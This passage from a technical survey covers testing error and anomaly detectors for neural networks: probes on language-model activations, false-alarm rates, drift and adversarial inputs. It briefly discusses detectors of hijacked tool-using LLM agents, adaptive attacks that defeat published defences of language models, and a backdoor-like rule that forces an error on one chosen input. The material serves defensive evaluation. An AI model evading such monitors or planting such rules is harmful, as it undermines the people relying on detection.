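| Logistic regression without regularisation | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with regularisation | 0.952 |
| Full whitening, then regularised logistic regression | 0.790 |

If the scores for right and wrong answers were Gaussian with equal spread, the rise in AUROC from 0.834 to 0.952 would increase the share of wrong answers caught at a 1% false positive rate from 17% to 51%. With shuffled labels, the AUROC was 0.500. The low AUROC for full whitening confirms the earlier warning that dividing by tiny variances inflates noise.

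When Lee and colleagues removed the direction between the means, the AUROC fell to 0.499. Removing that direction makes the two means equal along every remaining direction, which leaves a linear rule with almost nothing to use. Lee and colleagues take the drop as evidence that one direction dominates the signal, but it would have occurred however much the other directions had helped. The other directions help by cancelling variation that right and wrong answers share, as the unshifted coordinate did for the tilted ellipses.

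Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used a regularised Fisher discriminant to separate true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They varied the constant added to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. The AUROC peaked at 0.96 to 0.98 when this constant was near the average variance per coordinate, while the difference of the means alone gave 0.60 to 0.89.

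These high values come from text that the researchers supplied. In a small test on Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues took the mean-difference direction from supplied answers and applied it to answers the model had written. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than chance, although a probe had reached 0.943 on the supplied answers. Catching a model's own errors therefore requires training on answers it wrote.

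### Whether wider models separate better

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, compared how well models of different widths (the length of their hidden states) separate prompts about pleasant events from prompts about unpleasant ones. They projected the hidden states of four models onto their top two principal components. In the last layer, the two kinds of prompt formed distinct clusters in the models with more than 3,000 dimensions but overlapped heavily in the narrower ones. In the third layer, they overlapped in every model. Linear probes on a broader range of models were clearly more accurate above about 2,000 dimensions than below.

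The experiment can't show that width is the cause, because the narrow models (Qwen 0.5B and GPT-XL) and the wide ones (Qwen 7B and Llama 2 7B) also differ in parameter count, training data and general ability. A more capable model may represent emotion more consistently for reasons unrelated to width. The plots are also weak evidence that the narrow models lack a separating direction, because they show only the two components with the most variance, which may not include it. The probes are better evidence on that point, but they don't isolate the effect of width either.

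Research on wrong answers doesn't suggest a threshold at 2,000 dimensions either. Lee and colleagues tested 25 models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Models below 2 billion parameters, which are usually no more than about 2,000 dimensions wide, had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91, and the largest models approached 0.98. In the three main models, which are about 4,000 dimensions wide, 200 selected coordinates gave 98.3% of the AUROC obtained with all coordinates. Reading the signal therefore takes far fewer than 2,000 numbers, although a network may need more than that to compute it.

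Training can change separation even when width stays the same. Lee and colleagues found that the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.951 to 0.959 after the model was trained to follow instructions. Isolating the effect of width would require models that differ only in width, trained on the same data and compared at equal ability.

### Errors that look certain

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, so a probe could help most with these errors. In tests of Qwen3 on trivia, Phillips and colleagues found that many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero. The probe's scores for these answers varied widely and often rated the wrong ones as riskier, but the study gives no AUROC for this group alone.

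*Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) tested whether confident errors are internally fragile. GPT-4.1-mini answered 532 yes-or-no factual questions and stated its confidence in each answer. When it had to answer every question, 21% of its answers were wrong despite high stated confidence. Okutomi then gave three open models 40 of the questions behind these errors and 40 that GPT-4.1-mini had answered correctly with high confidence. To test fragility, Okutomi added small random changes to the input and measured how far the last token's hidden state moved relative to the size of the change.

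| Model | Movement, confident and right | Movement, confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 15.0 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The largest gap is about 0.13 standard deviations, which for Gaussian scores would give an AUROC of 0.54. A confident error can therefore be as stable as a right answer. However, the groups are based on GPT-4.1-mini's mistakes, and the three open models may have answered some of those questions correctly. The measurement also uses only the length of each change in the hidden state, so it doesn't rule out a direction that separates the two groups.

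Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) looked for such a direction in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* Their explanation is that some errors arise in the same way as correct answers. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may correctly complete a sentence about where he studied but wrongly complete one about where he was born. They classed an error as associated if blocking the flow of information from the subject's name changed the model's output more than it did on average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. The table gives AUROCs for separating each kind of error from correct answers.

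| Method | Llama 3 8B: associated | Llama 3 8B: unassociated | Mistral 7B: associated | Mistral 7B: unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

For associated errors, the probe picks up some information that answer probability misses, but too little to be useful alone. If scores were Gaussian, a probe with an AUROC of 0.69 would catch only about 5% of these errors at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with about 40% for a probe with an AUROC of 0.93.

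For Llama 3, associated errors made up 16% of all errors, but about 29% of errors about the most popular subjects. If a system mostly answers questions about well-known people and places, the detector would therefore miss more errors than you would expect from the overall AUROC.

### Separate directions for different tasks and errors

Several studies report that the direction separating right from wrong answers changes with the task. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on seven datasets of trivia, biology and maths, and found that most pairs of directions had a cosine below 0.5. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared the directions for three types of task in five models and found no cosine above 0.31. Lee and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.12 between the directions for their datasets.

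Estimation noise lowers the cosine between two probes, so a low cosine doesn't by itself show that two tasks need different directions. The vectors in Azizian and colleagues' main model have 3,584 dimensions. If the noise is equal in every direction and the true mean difference is $D=2$, two estimates of that difference, each from its own sample of 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, have a cosine of only about 0.36. A useful control is the cosine between two probes trained on separate halves of the same dataset.

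Performance on new datasets is stronger evidence. In Azizian and colleagues' study, probes transferred well between sets of factual questions, but usually poorly between those sets and the biology or maths sets. Training on six of the seven datasets still left a substantial gap on the seventh. The best weighted sum of the six datasets' directions also fell short, so the seventh direction wasn't just a mixture of the others.

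One probe can still cover several tasks if labels are available for all of them. A probe trained on all seven datasets performed only slightly worse than a separate probe for each, and so did a probe made by adding the seven sets of weights together. Azizian and colleagues attribute the summed probe's performance to the seven directions being nearly perpendicular, which keeps them from cancelling one another. This is a practical benefit of high dimension, but it doesn't provide a direction for a task without labels.

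The evidence that different kinds of error have separate directions is weaker. Cheang and colleagues found that unassociated errors form their own cluster, while associated errors overlap with correct answers. When they trained one probe on both kinds, its AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8, which suggests that one direction doesn't detect both equally well.

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether a probe can distinguish uncertain errors from confident ones. For each of 4,000 factual questions, they collected a greedy answer (the model's most probable token at each step) and five random samples. If none of the six answers was right, they called the error uncertain when at most two samples repeated the greedy answer, and confident when at least four did. Their probe flagged uncertain errors 21 to 32 percentage points more often than confident ones, but it didn't separate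 the two better than the entropy of the first answer token in any of the three models. They trained the probe to predict whether any of the six answers would be right, so one trained to distinguish the two kinds of error might do better.

These two experiments and Orgad and colleagues' work on error types each used questions from a single source, so they don't show whether a direction that detects one kind of error also works on a new task. Ordinary probes transfer poorly, which is a reason to doubt that it does. For now, a builder should collect labelled errors of each kind from the target task and run an output score alongside the probe, because the score doesn't need retraining when the task changes.

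## Testing a detector before relying on it

A detector that works well on the examples used to build it can still fail in use, because new anomalies may differ from the old ones and anomalies are usually much rarer in practice than in a test set. To check for this, a builder can keep separate data for each purpose, leave out one type of anomaly at a time, compare the detector with the simplest available score, and repeat the test with fewer dimensions. The builder can then use the measured rates to estimate how many alarms will be real.

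### Separate data for each job

Any detector needs the three-way split described for correctors, with separate inputs for fitting, setting thresholds and final testing. The builder should make choices such as the layer or the number of clusters during fitting, and use the final set only once. All the frames of one video, or all the scans of one patient, should go into the same set so that near-copies don't end up in different sets.

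One of many thresholds may look good by luck. Gogulapati tried 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. The best entropy-based rule accepted 846 of the 1,000 images reserved for setting thresholds, and 15 of those (1.8%) were errors. After correcting for all 315 combinations, Gogulapati could claim only that the true error rate was below 4.0%. The measured rate on the 10,000 test images was 2.05%.

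Mistakes in the test set can make a good detector look useless. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the anomaly, and got an AUROC of 0.326. The network had trained on memos, and the detector's normal data included them, so it correctly scored them as normal. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. One warning sign is that a linear classifier trained with labels separates the supposed anomaly perfectly, while every detector that doesn't use labels does badly. In a controlled check, this pattern appeared in 18 of 20 contaminated tests and 1 of 32 clean ones.

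Test collections for OOD detection can also contain objects from the known classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports that cleaning 11 such collections cut the average false positive rate from 22.6% to 12.2%.

### One anomaly type at a time

The builder estimates how the detector will handle a new type of anomaly by removing one known type from the fitting data, refitting the detector, and testing it on the removed type. The removed type must not influence any other choice, such as which layer to use. The builder repeats this for every known type and reports each result separately.

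The table gives invented results for a detector with three known types of anomaly. The last column assumes Gaussian scores with equal spread.

| Anomaly | Test examples | AUROC, type in the fitting data | AUROC, type left out | Caught at a 5% false positive rate, type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photographs | 600 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 90% |
| X-rays | 300 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 75% |
| Night-time photographs | 100 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 5% |
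| Weighted average | 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.92 | 77% |

The detector has an average AUROC of 0.92 but misses 95% of night-time photographs if it was trained without any. The average is still high because only a tenth of the test anomalies are night-time photographs. If the test included 20 of them instead of 100, the average would be 0.96, although the detector would be no better.

Each type also needs enough test examples. At the usual 95% confidence level, a detector that catches all ten examples of a type could still have a true detection rate as low as 74%. To show that the rate is at least 95%, the detector must catch 59 out of 59.

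Real detectors have blind spots like this. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) tested eight detectors of unusual graphs (networks of linked points, such as molecules). Seven detected all three types of anomaly that changed a graph's size. For six types that left the size unchanged, the detectors failed (an AUROC of 0.60 or less) in 81% of the 48 pairings of detector and type.

If people can review only a fixed number of alarms, the builder should count the types of anomaly among the alarms they will review. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) inserted five types of anomaly into a company's ledger of about 280,000 postings. Three detectors each put an average of 98 anomalies among their top 100 postings, but at least 95.8 of those 98 were postings to accounts that nobody had used before. A nearest-neighbour detector found only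 a third as many anomalies, but they covered several types.

Training the detector on reviewers' decisions helped it find more anomalies, but hardly any more types of anomaly. On a public ledger with eight types, the number of anomalies found per 100 reviews rose from 40.0 to 68.3, while the number of types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. Reviewers can label only what the detector shows them, so a type that never reaches the top of the list never enters the training data.

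### The cheapest score at the same false positive rate

The next step is to compare the detector with the network's confidence or another easily computed score at the same false positive rate, as suggested for correctors. Suppose the detector catches 80 of 100 held-out errors and confidence catches 70. If only the detector catches 15 of the errors and only confidence catches 5, the difference of 10 has a standard error of about $\sqrt{15+5}=4.5$ and is probably real. If the detector alone catches 28 and confidence alone catches 18, the standard error is 6.8, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

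A more elaborate detector can do worse in this comparison. Balachandran's detector ran the network 26 times for each input. With the memos removed, its AUROC was 0.911, compared with 0.937 for a plain Mahalanobis distance, which needs one run. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) compares ways to detect that an attacker has taken control of a tool-using language model. In one comparison, when 2% of runs were attacks, only a classifier based on weighted word counts raised more real alarms than false ones.

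### Repeating the test with 1, 10, 100 and all dimensions

If the detector beats the low-compute score, the builder can test whether the extra dimensions are responsible by fitting the same kind of detector to 1, 10, 100 and then all directions of the representation, and comparing the results on held-out data.

It is better to rank the directions by how well they separate errors from normal inputs in the fitting data than by variance, because the directions with the most variance may be unrelated to errors. The builder should also choose the regularisation again at each vector length. Otherwise, the longest vectors may do badly only because the setting doesn't suit them.

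The table shows what to expect in three simple cases, using the earlier formula for estimated means. It assumes 1,000 independent directions with variance 1, and a detector fitted on 100 errors and 100 normal inputs. The directions that separate the two groups come first.

| Directions used | One shifts by 2 | Ten shift by 0.7 | All shift by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
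| 100 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.76 | over 0.999 |

Only the last column supports using the whole vector. In the middle column, ten directions work much better than one and also better than all 1,000. A builder who compared only one direction with all 1,000 would see a small gain and miss the best detector.

A fall at the largest size can also mean there are too few errors to estimate the weights. The builder can check by repeating the test with half the fitting examples. In the middle column, halving the examples would lower the AUROC for all 1,000 directions from 0.76 to 0.70, so collecting more errors should raise the AUROC.

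If the AUROC stays near 0.5 at every size, the representation probably lacks the information the detector needs. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials, tested detectors in 264 settings. Every detector that used no labels had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance, and detectors trained with labels reached only 0.554.

### From error rates to real alarms

A detector that catches 95% of anomalies and flags 5% of normal inputs has an AUROC of 0.99 if its scores for the two groups are Gaussian with equal spread. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an anomaly. Among 100,000 inputs, the detector catches 95 of the 100 anomalies and also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs. Of its 5,090 alarms, 1.9% are real.

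The general formula, which *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies to detectors of AI-generated images, is

$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{\pi\,d}{\pi\,d+(1-\pi)\,f},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are anomalies, $d$ the share of anomalies caught and $f$ the false positive rate. That study compared a single detector with an ensemble whose false positive rate was 9.4 times as high. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's alarms would be real, compared with 13% of the ensemble's.

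Moving the threshold trades missed anomalies for false alarms. For the detector in the example, the choices per 100,000 inputs include these:

| False positive rate | Anomalies caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 83 | 999 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 100 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 33 | 10 | 77% |

If reviewers can check only about 160 alarms in every 100,000 inputs, the third row is the best they can do. If review capacity isn't the limit, the threshold should depend on costs. The cheapest rule flags an input when its likelihood ratio exceeds

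$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a missed anomaly}}.$$

If one input in 1,000 is anomalous and a missed anomaly is as bad as 200 false alarms, the detector should flag an input when its likelihood ratio of anomalous to normal exceeds $999/200 \approx 5.0$. At this threshold, it flags 1.6% of normal inputs and catches 88% of anomalies. Only 5% of its alarms are real, but a stricter threshold would do more harm overall because it would miss more anomalies.

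Setting a threshold that flags 0.1% of normal inputs requires far more held-out normal inputs than setting one that flags 1%. With 100,000 held-out inputs, about 100 score above the 0.1% threshold, so the estimated false-positive rate has a relative error of about 10%.

The test inputs should also resemble the ones the detector will receive in use. One detector of hijacked agents in *What Standard Evaluations Hide* had an AUROC of 0.879, but at the threshold chosen to catch 80% of attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms were real when 2% of runs were attacks. That figure is for the study's mixture of harmless runs. It would be 11.7% with only ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% with only those that were hard to tell from attacks.

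Builders rarely know the exact share of cases that are attacks, $\pi$, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting the result for a range of plausible values. It also suggests checking only the most important decisions, such as large payments, if attacks are more common among them. For a detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless cases, raising the share of attacks from 0.1% to 1% raises the share of alarms that are real from 8% to 48%.

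### When normal inputs drift

Drift multiplies false alarms by more at stricter thresholds. A rise of half a standard deviation in the average score increased a corrector's false positive rate from 1% to 3.4%. The same rise would increase a rate of 0.1% to 0.48%, so the 100 false alarms in the example would become 480. A 20% wider spread of scores would have almost the same effect. At a false positive rate of 5%, the same rise in the average would multiply false alarms by only 2.5.

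Tracking the share of inputs that the detector flags helps reveal drift. When anomalies are rare, most alarms are usually false, so a sudden rise in this share often means that the normal inputs have changed. It could also mean that anomalies have become more common, so someone should look at a sample of the flagged inputs before changing the threshold.

Resetting the threshold on recent, unchecked inputs can set it too high, because some of those inputs may be anomalies. In the example, about half of the highest-scoring 0.1% of inputs would be anomalies. A threshold that flags that 0.1% would therefore have a false positive rate of 0.05%, and detection would fall from 58% to 50%. The builder should remove confirmed anomalies before calculating the new threshold.

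Automatic drift alarms need testing too. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring and found that the population stability index, a common measure, gave false alarms nearly every day when used on batches of fewer than 200 inputs. Correcting for repeated tests reduced false alarms for several other methods but made them less sensitive to real drift.

A detector needs to be tested again after the network is retrained, even if the inputs haven't changed. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) applied 21 OOD detectors to 56 versions of one network design, each trained differently on ImageNet. No detector was best for all of them. Detection improved with the network's accuracy up to a point, but got worse with the advanced training methods that gave the highest accuracy.

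### Inputs chosen by an opponent

Neither these tests nor the separation theorems cover an opponent who chooses inputs to avoid the detector. The theorems assume that the error is a random draw, which is unlikely to land in any given small region, but an opponent can search for the region where the detector fails.

Grechuk and colleagues say that being able to correct an AI system also makes it possible to attack it. Someone with access to the system could add a rule, similar to a corrector's, that causes an error on one chosen input, and ordinary tests would probably not reveal it.

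Published detectors of adversarial inputs have often failed against attackers who take the detector into account. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten proposed detection methods, and that later researchers defeated thirteen other defences. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites two 2025 evaluations with similar results, one of eight defences of language models and one of twelve. One exception is PAD, a defence against printed patterns that confuse cameras, which remained largely effective in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025).

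In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested four common types of detector and a new one of their own, a second network that checks the first network's label. They trained this verifier on attacks aimed at it. They set every detector's threshold to flag about 5% of normal images. The table gives the share of successful attacks that each detector missed when the attacker knew how it worked.

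| Detector | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 99% | 97% | over 99% |
| Energy | 99% | 97% | over 99% |
| Mahalanobis distance, ignoring correlations | 100% | 97% | over 99% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Verifier, limit on the change to each pixel | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| Verifier, limit on the total change | 96% | 95% | 38% |

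The Mahalanobis and logistic detectors use many internal values but missed as many attacks as the scores that use only the output, so the extra dimensions gave no added protection here. The verifier did clearly better, but it still missed more than half the attacks of the kind it was trained on, and nearly all attacks of the other kind on two of the three datasets.

If someone might plausibly attack the detector, its builder should ask specialists who know the whole design to test how well it resists attack, and should report those results separately from how well it detects ordinary errors.

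### Input size and adversarial inputs

Several theorems extend the earlier concentration-of-measure argument to suggest that adversarial inputs are unavoidable in high dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this prediction and its assumptions. Dimension here means the number of values in the image, not the length of the network's representation.

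One study shrank the images in three collections to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels across, which kept the content the same while the number of values per image ranged from 12,288 to 480,000. It trained 192 networks, using four designs and four training methods, three of which were defences against attack. For each network, it measured the smallest distortion that changed the label of 90% of the images the network had classified correctly. The table gives this distortion for the most resistant network at each size, as the mean squared change per value in millionths, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

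| Images | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 | 15-fold |
| Dishes of food | 316 | 149 | 87 | 57 | 6-fold |
| Output of ten image generators | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 23-fold |

Larger images were easier to attack in all three collections. Forcing one particular wrong label took about two to four times as much distortion on average as causing any wrong label, and that distortion was also lower for larger images.

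The results agree with the direction of the theorems, but the images don't meet the assumptions. In one well-known theorem by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, an image has $n$ values between 0 and 1, and $U$ is the highest probability density of its class. For any classifier that assigns less than half of all possible images to that class, the probability that the image is already misclassified, or has an adversarial version within a mean squared change of $\gamma$, is at least

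$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi n\gamma}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}.$$

With $U=1$, $n=12{,}288$ and $\gamma=0.0001$, this is 99.7%. If $U$ stays bounded as $n$ grows, the probability tends to 1 for any fixed $\gamma$.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies by fitting a box around its images. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of values rose, so the density must grow at least as fast. For food images 64 pixels across, the average estimate implies that $U$ is at least $e^{18{,}800}$. The theorem's lower bound on the probability is then far below zero, so it provides no guarantee for these images.

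The exact volumes are uncertain because the study had too few original images to fit the boxes. It added altered copies, such as rotated and cropped versions, until each class had at least 30,000 images. Copies of a few hundred photographs may fill much less space than all possible photographs of the same kind.

The distortion also fell by less than the simplest prediction. If $U$ stayed the same, the distortion for a given probability would fall in proportion to $1/n$, which is 39-fold between the smallest and largest images. The measured reductions were 6- to 23-fold. The total squared change therefore rose with image size, even though the change per value fell.

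The study removes one argument that adversarial inputs are inevitable for real images, but it doesn't show that they can be avoided. A robust classifier would also need the classes to be far enough apart, which the study didn't measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the structure of real images or the design of the networks. Whichever it is, a system that passed an attack test on small images needs a new test before it is used on larger ones.
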